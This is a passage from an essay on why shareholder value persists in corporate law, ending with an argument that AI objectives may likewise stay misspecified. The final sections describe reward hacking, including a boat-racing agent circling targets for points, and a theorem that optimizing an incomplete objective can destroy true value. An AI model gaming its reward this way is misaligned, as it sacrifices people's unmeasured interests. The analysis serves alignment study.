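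Survival is also an unreliable sign of merit. Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that a badly run company can drive out a better one if its owners accept low returns and it underprices its products. Wilson (2016), in *How Putting Shareholders First Harms Investors, Corporations, and the Public*, cites a study of 136 newly listed American companies, in which those that treated their employees best were much more likely to survive five years. Wilson argues that if competition reliably selected good practices, treating employees well would have become normal long ago. But companies with good prospects may be better able to afford to treat their employees well. And if treating employees well does help a company survive, a board that cares only about shareholders has a reason to do it.

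Hansmann and Kraakman themselves provide the best evidence that an arrangement can be universal without being the best. Every major economy limits shareholders' liability for the harm their companies do to strangers. They think this rule encourages far too much risk, and that it survives because its victims are badly placed to oppose it. People who don't yet know that a company will injure them cannot bargain with it, and they rarely organize politically. Hansmann and Kraakman considered this a limited exception because most people who deal with a company, unlike DuPont's neighbours, have a contract with it.

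In *Reflections on the End of History for Corporate Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2011) separated their claim that a worldwide consensus was forming around shareholder value from their claim that shareholder value was efficient. They still believed both, but accepted that the consensus could be mistaken. They also allowed that some societies might reasonably prefer a dependable job in one's hometown to cheaper smartphones.

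### Path dependence

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on where things started as well as on present conditions. *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (Bebchuk and Roe, 1999) used this idea to explain why rich countries with similar economies had very different patterns of company ownership. Most large American companies had scattered shareholders, whereas 85% of the largest German companies had an owner with at least a quarter of the votes.

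Let $S_0$ be a country's ownership structures at the start, and let $S_1$ and $R_1$ be its structures and corporate rules later on. Bebchuk and Roe claim that

$$S_1 = f(R_1, S_0) \quad\text{and}\quad R_1 = g(S_0).$$

Early structures therefore affect later ones directly, and also indirectly by shaping the rules.

Path dependence is not proof of waste, because some of the direct effect is efficient. It can make sense to keep an old factory running even if nobody would build it today, because the money has already been spent. Companies with scattered owners have similarly invested in incentive pay and independent directors, and the accountants, bankers and lawyers around them have developed skills to match. A company also benefits from using a form that others already understand.

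Some lock-in is wasteful, because people who profit from an arrangement may have the power to keep it. Suppose a founder controls a company and owns half its shares, which are together worth 100. The founder also extracts private benefits worth 20, such as contracts for a relative's business. With scattered owners and no such benefits, the shares would be worth 130. The total value would rise from 120 to 130, but the founder's part would fall from 70 to 65, so the founder refuses the change.

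Hansmann and Kraakman replied that the founder could profit from the improvement by first buying out the other shareholders. In this example, the founder could buy their half of the shares for 50, sell the whole company for 130 and end up with 80. But if the law entitles the other shareholders to half of the improved value, the founder must pay them 65, keeps 65 and again prefers to do nothing. Hansmann and Kraakman expected the law to be lenient in countries that already let controlling owners take company value for themselves.

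Bebchuk and Roe were explaining who owns companies, but extending their theory to shareholder value as a corporate objective seems reasonable. A board could compensate its own executives for giving up options, much as a buyer can compensate a founder, but it couldn't compensate all the fund managers, analysts and advisers whose work is built around the share price.

### Illustration: why no company moves first

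Suppose every company earns 10 under the current objective. A company that switches alone earns 7, because investors don't know how to judge it and charge it more for capital. If all companies switch, investors learn the new measure, workers and suppliers become more willing to commit themselves, and each company earns 12.

| | No other company switches | All the others switch |
|---|---|---|
| This company stays | 10 | 10 |
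| This company switches | 7 | 12 |

Everyone would prefer 12, but nobody will go first. If the gain from switching grows steadily with the fraction $x$ of other companies that have switched, a company should join them when

$$7 + 5x > 10,$$

which means when $x$ is above 60%. A temporary push past that point would be enough, since no company would then want to go back. Stein's model of short-termism is less hopeful, because companies there are always tempted to cheat and an agreement would need permanent enforcement.

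Hansmann and Kraakman could accept every number in the table except the 12, which is what each company would earn if all of them switched. If that number were 9, the current objective would be better for companies. In both cases, we would see nearly every company keep the current objective and the occasional company that leaves do badly, so such failures can't show which number is right.

A general switch might also reduce each company's earnings by 1, to 9, while the people around them gained 4 per company. Society would be better off by 3 per company, but no executive would want the change, so companies would never agree to it.

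The finance chiefs who admitted giving up long-run value to meet quarterly forecasts seem to be caught in something like Stein's trap. But a company that escaped quarterly targets could still pursue long-run shareholder value, so the evidence for lock-in is much stronger for quarterly targets than for shareholder value itself.

### Pay, investors, training and lobbying

Pay contracts make abandoning shareholder value expensive for the people who would have to decide on it. An executive with 400,000 options to buy shares at $50 stands to gain $10 million when the price is $75. If a new objective lowers the share price by 10%, to $67.50, the gain drops to $7 million, so the executive loses 30% of it while shareholders lose 10% of the value of their shares. The board can write different contracts in future, but options already granted may run for years.

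Large investors have made promises of their own. Hart and Zingales looked at the voting guidelines of the five biggest American mutual fund families in 2022 and found that four expressly committed themselves to economic value or shareholder value, while Fidelity referred only to shareholders' "interests". The law reinforces these promises. ERISA, a 1974 statute, requires managers of workplace pensions to act only to provide "benefits" to savers, and in 2014 the Supreme Court interpreted this to mean financial benefits. A fund that openly gave up returns for a social goal would risk losing every workplace pension plan as a customer. Hart and Zingales say this is why even the most socially concerned funds describe climate change as a financial risk.

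Many of the savers are also workers, whose losses as employees may offset their gains as shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that even union pension funds press companies to put shareholders first.

Analysts' earnings forecasts also help hold the objective in place, because they let investors compare any two companies quickly. A company that pursued another objective, such as the welfare of its workers, would have to persuade investors to learn a measure that no rival reported. Until then, investors would keep judging the company by its earnings.

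Activist funds penalize companies more directly for giving up shareholder value. An activist fund buys a small stake in a company and campaigns for changes that it expects to raise the share price, such as selling a division or replacing directors. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its board has knowingly passed up changes that would raise the share price by 10%. A fund that buys 5% of the company and spends $10 million on a campaign gains $50 million on its shares if the board makes those changes. The fund doesn't need to buy control, so a poison pill gives the board limited protection. It does need other shareholders' votes, but many of those votes belong to institutions that have promised their clients good returns.

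Business training helps perpetuate the shareholder objective. Acemoglu and colleagues found that boards with more business-trained directors are more likely to choose a business-trained chief executive, and such executives share less of the profit with workers. Advisers spread the same ideas from company to company. Hansmann and Kraakman credit a worldwide network of law firms, accountants, investment banks and consultants with much of the success of the shareholder model. An executive who wanted to abandon the model would probably have to go against the advice of most of the professionals the company employs.

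The effects of lobbying are more mixed. In 2011 the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down a rule that would have let investors holding 3% of a company's shares put their own candidates for director on its ballot. That victory protected managers from shareholders, but Hansmann and Kraakman note that managers' defenders no longer ask the public to trust executives' benevolence, as they did in the 1950s. These defenders instead argue that such rules would help hedge funds and union pension funds enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense.

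Lobbying over regulation does more to entrench the objective. Hansmann and Kraakman, like Friedman, rely on laws outside company law to protect workers, customers and neighbours. But if a pollution rule would cost a company $50 million, its shareholders gain if the company can stop the rule by spending less than that on lobbying. The objective therefore gives companies a reason to weaken the laws that are supposed to keep it from harming these groups.

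### What the law requires of directors

People often say that the law obliges directors to maximize shareholder value. They usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision.

Henry Ford controlled the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge were minority shareholders. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, recounts that the company had paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915 and still held a surplus of about $112 million. Ford then announced that the special dividends would stop. He wanted to spend the money on expansion, including a huge factory at River Rouge, and spoke of paying better wages and benefiting society.

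When the Dodges sued, the court made the company pay a special dividend of more than $19 million, but let the expansion go ahead because "judges are not business experts." It also remarked that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." Rhee considers this remark unnecessary because the court could have treated the case as an ordinary dispute about a controlling owner who was unfair to minority shareholders.

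Rhee finds that the case never had much influence on other courts. Law reviews cited it 1,145 times between 1919 and 2019, but citations rose sharply only after 1980. Rhee concludes that shareholder primacy was not established in American law until then. This conclusion probably goes too far, because lawyers were already citing the case when they advised directors in the 1950s, and a count of citations in judgments and journals misses such advice.

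A more recent case involved craigslist, a website that carries mostly free classified ads. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who owned the rest, later adopted a poison pill that in effect stopped eBay from selling its stake in one block. They said they wanted to preserve the site's culture of public service after their deaths.

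In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the pill. It found that the two men had adopted it to punish eBay for competing with craigslist, and had made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture made money for shareholders. The court held that they had to promote the company's value for all its shareholders, because they had chosen to make it a for-profit company and had accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

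The ruling was narrower than this sentence suggests. The court did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and it acknowledged that the two men could keep the site as it was as long as they held a majority. Nobody could have objected if they had been the only shareholders.

The business judgment rule protects directors in most cases. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest, a court will uphold any decision that has a rational business purpose. The Chancery Court explained that directors may give to charity or pay higher wages if they can rationally think that doing so will eventually benefit shareholders, a standard that almost any decent act meets. Courts are stricter when a board fights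 off a bidder or sells the company.

Lynn Stout concluded that there is no enforceable duty to maximize shareholder value, and called the Ford case "a doctrinal oddity largely irrelevant to corporate law and corporate practice." Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues instead that Delaware directors must treat shareholders' welfare as the end and may consider other groups only as a means to it. Robert Miller also finds, in his abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that Delaware follows the shareholder theory.

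Stout and Strine disagree less about what courts do than about what it means. On either view, a board that raises wages will win in court if it gives a plausible business reason. Stout is right that the duty rarely changes the result of a lawsuit. But craigslist's owners lost partly because they openly rejected the goal of maximizing shareholders' wealth, which is hard to explain if the law doesn't set a goal. It may be most accurate to say that American directors have great freedom in what they do but, at least in Delaware, much less freedom in the goals they can admit to.

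### Why a rarely enforced duty still binds

Hart and Zingales point out that this arrangement encourages managers to lie. If Costco's managers want to use fewer antibiotics in chickens to protect public health, they are safe as long as they claim it will be profitable in the long run. The lie prevents an honest discussion with shareholders about how much profit to give up. It also works only for sacrifices that managers can plausibly describe as investments, and a careful executive may never propose the others.

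Henry Ford's mistake was arguably that he testified too candidly, when he could have defended his plans as a way to sell more cars. One scholar quoted by Kawaguchi ranks his testimony among the worst that any corporate defendant has ever given.

Directors also learn about the law mostly from lawyers, who have good reason to be cautious. Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), another law firm's note, warned readers who want to run a company "as a hobby" not to take investors' money. Directors are unlikely to be sued for following such advice too strictly. Even a small risk of an embarrassing trial can deter them from ignoring it when the benefit would go entirely to workers or neighbours, who will probably never know.

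The belief that the law requires directors to maximize shareholder value is also convenient for executives. An executive who closes a factory can tell the workers that the law left no alternative, which is easier than defending the decision. Investors who share the belief will feel cheated by anything less than the highest possible value, and may vote against the directors regardless of how a court would have ruled.

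Belief in the duty is probably not the main obstacle, since legal permission to serve other people does not seem to have made a large difference. In the 1980s, many states passed laws that let directors consider employees, customers and others when making business decisions. Miller argues that the real purpose of these laws was to help managers fend off takeovers. Directors with this permission still answer to the same shareholders at the next election, and still work with executives whose wealth depends on the share price.

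## Attempts to change the objective

Reformers have tried to make shareholder value less dominant by giving directors new permissions, ending a tax break, issuing declarations and creating a new kind of corporation. Each attempt tests the idea of lock-in, because it changes one factor that may keep the objective in place and leaves the rest alone. If companies then carry on as before, either the remaining factors were enough to prevent change or the companies didn't want to change.

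### Laws that let directors consider other people

More than thirty states, but not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which let directors consider workers, customers and others. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2022) examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms in which such a law applied.

These sales are a good test because the new owners often borrow heavily and cut costs, and because the directors could trade some of the price for other terms. If a buyer will pay $50 a share for 100 million shares, a constituency statute allows the directors to accept $49.50 and ask the buyer to set aside the $50 million difference as severance pay for anyone it dismisses.

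Directors made very little use of this freedom. They obtained gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but hardly anything for anyone else. When buyers made promises to other groups, those groups had no right to enforce them, according to ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020). Some workers and suppliers already had contracts that entitled them to payments after a sale, but a law that lets directors do more is useful only if such contracts are not enough.

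Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that directors were allowed to protect other people but had no incentive to do so beyond what served shareholders. This supports lock-in, since the law changed while directors' pay and prospects still depended on shareholders. Executives and directors also gained from the bargaining, so it is hard to argue that competition forced directors to hand every available dollar to shareholders, and there was probably room to do something for workers.

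The study covers only companies that agreed to a sale, so it leaves out any board that used its permission to turn a bidder away. Directors also have the least to gain from looking after workers during a sale, because the buyer will soon be the one who needs their goodwill. The same directors may have been more generous in ordinary years, when they needed that goodwill themselves.

### Ending the tax break for performance pay

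In 2017 Congress removed one tax incentive for share-based pay by repealing performance pay's exemption from the $1 million limit on deductible executive pay. A company that pays its chief executive a $1 million salary and $8 million in performance pay can no longer deduct the $8 million, which costs it $1.68 million a year at the new corporate tax rate of 21%.

In *Examining the Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act on Executive Compensation*, Lisa De Simone, Charles McClure and Bridget Stomberg found no evidence that companies responded to the law by cutting executives' total pay or moving away from performance pay.

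So by 2017 share-based pay no longer depended on the tax break, whatever part the break had played in the 1990s. But the repeal was a weak test of this, because it only stopped the tax system from favouring performance pay. It did not make large salaries any cheaper, since companies had been unable to deduct those since 1993, and a board that was content with its existing contracts had no reason to rewrite them.

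Since 2011, shareholders of most large American companies have also held advisory votes on executive pay, and the firms that advise institutions how to vote tend to oppose packages that they think depend too little on performance. A board that returned to plain salaries would have risked losing such a vote. This looks like lock-in, unless shareholders vote this way because share-based pay makes executives work better for them. The pay data don't show which explanation is right.

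### The Business Roundtable changes its mind again

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a Business Roundtable statement that replaced the group's 1997 doctrine of putting stockholders first. They declared a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders" and listed customers, employees, suppliers and communities before shareholders.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. A chief executive would normally ask the board before changing a company's purpose, so most signatories probably did not think they were changing it.

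Bebchuk and Tallarita read the companies' governance documents for a second paper, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* At the end of 2020, most of the companies' guidelines still put shareholders first, including most of those revised since the statement. Shareholders submitted more than forty proposals asking companies how they would carry out their commitment, and none of the companies accepted that the commitment required any change.

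Defenders of the statement can reply that companies may change their conduct without changing their documents, since boards already had wide freedom to raise wages. Many companies also said they needed no changes because they already treated their stakeholders well. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, tested that claim against government records and found that in the years before the statement, signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in the same industries. This makes the claim less believable, though it doesn't show how signatories behaved afterwards.

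Executives may also see no conflict between the two doctrines. *Americans are losing faith in capitalism. The problem isn't capitalism* (Dhar and Iwata, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 200 chief executives, who generally regarded value for customers and employees as essential to long-term shareholder value. Its main example is Walmart, which spent billions of dollars on its workers, lower prices and technology. When Walmart disclosed in 2015 how much this spending would reduce earnings, its shares fell about 10% in a day. Its market value passed $1 trillion in February 2026.

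If most executives think like this, shareholder value may have survived partly because it allows companies to treat people decently when doing so is profitable. But Dhar and Iwata chose companies whose investments had worked, or seemed to be working. The Walton family also owned about half of Walmart's shares in 2015, so its managers could ignore a bad day on the stock market more safely than most.

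The statement did not change pay, voting rights or the law. Executives could sign it without giving anything up, whether they believed in shareholder value or felt trapped by it, so its failure to change companies is only weak evidence for either explanation.

### Environmental and social targets in pay

Some companies went beyond declarations and changed what they paid executives for. In 2021, 73% of S&P 500 companies linked some executive pay to environmental or social results, up from 66% in 2020, according to the Conference Board, a business research group. Common targets included workplace safety, carbon emissions and the number of women and members of ethnic minorities in senior jobs.

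The amounts at stake were usually small. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita found that most of the largest American companies with ESG pay targets did not disclose how much the targets counted for. Those that did mostly tied between 1.5% and 3% of the chief executive's pay to them. In a $15 million package, that is at most $450,000. An executive who also owned $100 million of the company's shares would gain more if the share price rose by half a percent.

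Giving these targets more weight would have caused other problems, because they are proxies too. A company can meet an emissions target by selling a coal-fired power station to a buyer who keeps it running. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that executives will neglect whatever the targets leave out, such as the treatment of suppliers.

Companies dropped many of the targets when the political climate changed. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to combat corporate diversity programmes that they considered illegal, and over the following year many companies removed diversity targets from their bonus plans. By contrast, share-based pay lost its tax advantage in 2017 with no visible effect. This is probably because shareholders profit when executives pursue a higher share price and will defend that incentive, whereas few shareholders lost money when the diversity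 targets disappeared. This fits lock-in quite well, but it also fits the view that shareholders keep incentives that work and drop fashionable ones.

### Public benefit corporations

Constituency statutes permit directors to consider people other than shareholders, but the directors of a public benefit corporation must do so. Delaware introduced this legal form in 2013, and the glasses retailer Warby Parker and several AI developers are among the companies that have adopted it. The company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which the directors must balance with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

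Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a customer or employee who thinks the directors have ignored them has no claim. The shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

Delaware's courts first ruled on what these directors owe in July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds that had already lent it $109 million offered $20 million more in return for the right to convert the old debt into shares.

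The conversion price was eventually $2.25 a share, which would give the funds about 48 million new shares. The same debt would have converted into only 7 million at $15.50, the price when MPower last raised money in 2021. The deal would raise the funds' stake from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. Owners of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one. Some shareholders sued, complaining that the committee should have searched harder for better terms.

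Under the Revlon decision of the 1980s, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook 2026) held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance several interests. If one bidder offers $50 a share and plans to stop lending to poorer students, and another offers $48 and plans to continue, the directors may choose the second.

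The law also protects these directors from liability if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not make a decision so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. The shareholders conceded that the committee was independent but complained that it had not looked hard enough for a better deal. That complaint concerned only their own financial interests. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing, but Cook ruled that they had raised this too late and without supporting facts. He pointed out that they could have demanded the company's records, and he dismissed the case.

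A company can therefore choose an objective other than shareholder value, and Delaware's courts will respect that choice even when control of the company changes. That does not mean the students benefited. The committee never had to show that it had considered them, and they could not have sued if it hadn't. The deal also gave the two funds the right to appoint seven directors between them, so investors will choose most of the people who balance these interests in future.

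Becoming a public benefit corporation changes what directors must consider but not who elects them or who provides the capital, so in practice the form may work much like a constituency statute. Shareholders do not always resist it. In 2021 Veeva Systems, a software company, became the first listed company to convert, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour. Few large listed companies have followed. Clear evidence that investors punish companies for converting would strengthen the lock-in explanation. Without such evidence, the simplest explanation is that most boards see little to gain.

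### Founders with most of the votes

Founders who hold most of the votes can resist pressure to raise the share price, since no bidder or activist fund can remove them. These founders usually hold a special class of shares with extra votes. If outsiders own 100 shares with one vote each and the founder owns 15 shares with ten votes each, the founder has 60% of the votes while owning 13% of the company. Founders' shares normally become ordinary ones when sold, so if this founder sold half of them, he or she would be left with about 41% of the votes.

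The company can avoid this by giving every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they own. The founder can then sell all 15 non-voting shares, which halves the founder's stake to 6.5% but leaves them with 60% of the votes.

Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, has shown how much freedom such votes provide. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, while investors complained about the billions of dollars it was spending on virtual reality. Nobody could dismiss Zuckerberg, and the spending continued. Yet he also cut about 21,000 jobs within a few months and promised a "year of efficiency". He may have decided that the investors were partly right. The falling share price also reduced his own large fortune and the pay of many employees, who received part of it in shares. Voting control protected him from dismissal but not from these effects.

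Two companies tried in 2026 to extend their founders' control with non-voting shares. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, proposed a plan to let its two founders keep control with stakes as small as 2%, according to lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). Jensen and Meckling would have expected founders with such small stakes to need close watching, but the plan would have left shareholders unable to replace either of them.

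The Delaware Court of Chancery blocked Cloudflare's plan in October. It found that shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the committee of directors who approved the plan were trying to appease the founders (Law360, *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*). In *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) object that the judge ruled this way despite accepting that the directors were independent and not negligent. Delaware passed a law in 2025 to protect deals that such a committee approves in good faith, and they think the judge stretched the meaning of "good faith" to get around it. In November Cloudflare asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan (Cedar News, *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring*, 2026).

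Meta announced a similar plan in October, partly to pay for its work on AI. Non-voting shares would let it raise cash, buy companies and recruit AI researchers without reducing Zuckerberg's control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). He held about 60.6% of the votes in October. Union pension funds and other shareholders sued. Their lawyers estimate that Zuckerberg could immediately sell about $23.8 billion of the new shares he would receive. Meta has suspended the plan, and the court will hear the case in April 2027, according to a Chinese news report (金融界, 2026, *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元*).

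Shareholders in both disputes complained that founders would enrich themselves while keeping power, and defenders of shareholder value would want courts to prevent this. But a founder who wanted to put workers or the public first would need the same kind of protection from shareholders. If Delaware's courts make that protection harder to get, they will also make it harder for founders with better motives to put other goals ahead of shareholder value.

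### Japan, South Korea and Germany

Japanese companies have recently moved towards shareholder value. In 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies to pay more attention to their share price and cost of capital. At the time, about half the companies in its top tier had a market value below that of the net assets in their accounts. In January 2024 the exchange began publishing a list of companies that had responded. The economy ministry also told boards in 2023 to consider serious takeover offers sincerely. Buybacks reached record levels, and unsolicited bids became more common.

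Hansmann and Kraakman had predicted that Japan would move this way, and decades of low returns gave Japanese companies good reason to reconsider their priorities. The exchange's campaign shows that companies can change an entrenched objective when somebody pushes many of them at once, as the theory of lock-in suggests. But this change was probably easier than the reverse would be, because Japanese companies were adopting a measure that foreign investors already understood.

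South Korea changed its commercial law in July 2025 so that directors owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company. The reform was aimed mainly at the families who control conglomerates such as Samsung, often with small stakes. A merger between two companies in a conglomerate can favour the family at the expense of other shareholders without harming either company, so directors could approve it without breaching their old duty. The new law protects small shareholders from powerful ones, which is different from putting shareholders ahead of workers. South Korean share prices rose steeply in 2025, but demand for memory chips was also lifting the country's largest companies, so it is hard to tell how much the reform contributed.

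Germany has kept workers on its supervisory boards throughout. They hold a third of the seats at companies with more than 500 employees and half at those with more than 2,000. At the larger companies, though, shareholders in effect choose the chair, who can break a tie.

In 1994 Germany abolished the one-third rule for some newly founded companies but kept it for those that already existed. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Companies with worker directors did not pay higher wages or give workers a larger share of their income. They invested more in buildings and equipment, although critics had feared that worker directors would discourage investment. Shareholders still held two-thirds of the seats in these companies, and the study provides less evidence about the largest companies,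 where workers have half.

Few companies reserve board seats for workers unless the law makes them. Jensen and Meckling asked in 1979 why governments had to impose the arrangement if it benefited shareholders as well as workers. Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear answered in 1995 that it could increase what a company produces and still leave shareholders worse off. If worker directors raise output from 100 to 105 but raise the workers' share from 50 to 60, shareholders get 45 instead of 50, so they would not adopt the arrangement voluntarily. The German companies don't fit this explanation well, because their workers did not get a larger share. Their owners may dislike sharing control even when it costs them little.

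## The argument from corporations to AI objectives

Shareholder value has outlasted new laws, a lost tax break and its own supporters' declarations that they had given it up. Its history suggests an argument about AI:

1. Shareholder value leaves out things that people care about.
2. Companies pursue it hard enough for the omissions to do serious harm.
3. The pay, investments and expertise built around it make it costly to correct, even after people recognize its faults.
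4. AI development shares these features. Developers train models on measures that leave things out, the training is powerful, and people build businesses around the results.

Therefore the objectives of AI systems may stay misspecified after people know what is wrong with them.

The word "may" matters because one historical case can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. DuPont's pollution is good evidence for the first premise, but the evidence for the third is more mixed. The argument depends most on the fourth, since someone could accept all the claims about companies and still deny that AI resembles them.

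### Corporations as "slow AIs"

Science fiction writers made the comparison between corporations and AI popular in late 2017. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AI's". He had in mind the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up using the world's resources for them. Stross thought every company, whatever it sells, has a similar underlying goal of bringing in revenue. Its employees can't easily change that goal, because the company can replace any of them, including the chief executive.

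Stross also described something close to lock-in. Car makers needed roads, fuel and favourable laws, so they lobbied for them, and towns grew up around the car. This made it harder for buses and trams to compete. He said one has to look at car makers together with oil companies, road builders and insurers to see the maximizer.

Stross doubted that human-like AI would arrive soon and used the comparison mainly to explain the present. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) names Ted Chiang as another writer with the same idea. Chiang used it against people who feared AI, arguing in a BuzzFeed article that technology billionaires who imagined a ruthless superintelligence had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

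The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations and future AI systems are both "non-human optimizers" and would share some faults. But he argued that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He added that people can find resemblances between almost any two things. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was criticizing capitalism and had not tried to show that AI was safe.

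Alexander's warning about resemblances applies equally to people who use corporations to argue that AI is dangerous. The comparison is informative only if the same mechanism operates in corporations and AI.

Tim O'Reilly (2023), a technology publisher, identified one such mechanism in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*. He observed that executives and directors are supposed to restrain the company, but their stock options reward them for the same outcomes as the company. He also argued that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that own them. This second argument raises the same worry without assuming that AI systems resemble companies, since it requires only that owners get the AI systems they want.

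### Contracts and reward functions

Economists have long studied why it is hard to tell someone exactly what you want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this research to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training.

A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps, even though it seems complete. It doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to collect points by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

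Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in AI:

| Why contracts leave things out | Why reward functions leave things out |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every eventuality | Designers don't foresee every side effect |
| Drafting costs time and money | Engineering costs time and money |
| A court could not verify some outcomes | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals |
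| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward later |

They concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which supports the part of premise 4 about measures that leave things out. They also recommended weakening the reward for an easily measured task when that reward would draw effort away from an unmeasured one, as Holmstrom and Milgrom had recommended for human workers.

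Yet people manage quite well with incomplete contracts. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock it over. Law and social norms add unwritten terms to the worker's contract but not to the robot's reward. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose future jobs or feel ashamed.

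Company managers are human agents too, so the same unwritten terms should fill some of the gaps in shareholder value. They often do, but most of the penalties apply only if somebody notices the damage. The owner of the vase will see that it is broken, but DuPont's neighbours did not know their water contained PFOA, so they could not sue or shame the company.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI systems would have to learn to predict what a community would condemn. A fixed list of values would not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes of medical equipment to injured people, the community may not care about the vase, unless it is sacred.

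Today's language models have gone some way towards this. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and most would identify the vase as something to avoid without being told. Current systems therefore have information that the robot of 2018 lacked. But a system can have information about a norm without giving it weight. Alexander made this point about Facebook, whose employees know that users value friendships offline but have little incentive to act on that knowledge. A model trained hard enough to move boxes might likewise have the information that the vase matters and learn to ignore it. Experiments on models can test this possibility.

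### How an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm

Suppose we have 10 units of effort to divide between two things, $x$ and $y$. The true value of the result is $\sqrt{xy}$, so each is useless without the other. An AI system's objective counts only $x$.

| $x$ | $y$ | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The system isn't hostile to $y$. It takes effort away from $y$ because it can use that effort to raise $x$.

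Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and the objective counts only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- People want more of every attribute, and the objective rewards more of every attribute it counts.
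- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, for every level of utility $u$, the possible states with true utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded.
- The system keeps optimizing the same objective until its score is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.

The system will eventually push true utility below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

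In the proof, a state is acceptable if its true utility is at least the chosen level. Suppose the system is in the acceptable state that scores highest on the objective. It can still raise its score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. The new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. A system that keeps raising its score will therefore end up in an unacceptable state.

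In the example with 10 units, true value stops falling at zero because $y$ cannot go below zero. Some attributes can fall far below zero, as a bank balance can in overdraft. If each extra unit of $x$ adds 1 to true value and each unit of $y$ below zero subtracts 3, every further exchange lowers true value by 2. The loss is then limited only by how low $y$ can go.

Optimizing an incomplete objective can also help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The objective counts only revenue and engagement. The overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the system starts by neglecting what the objective counts:

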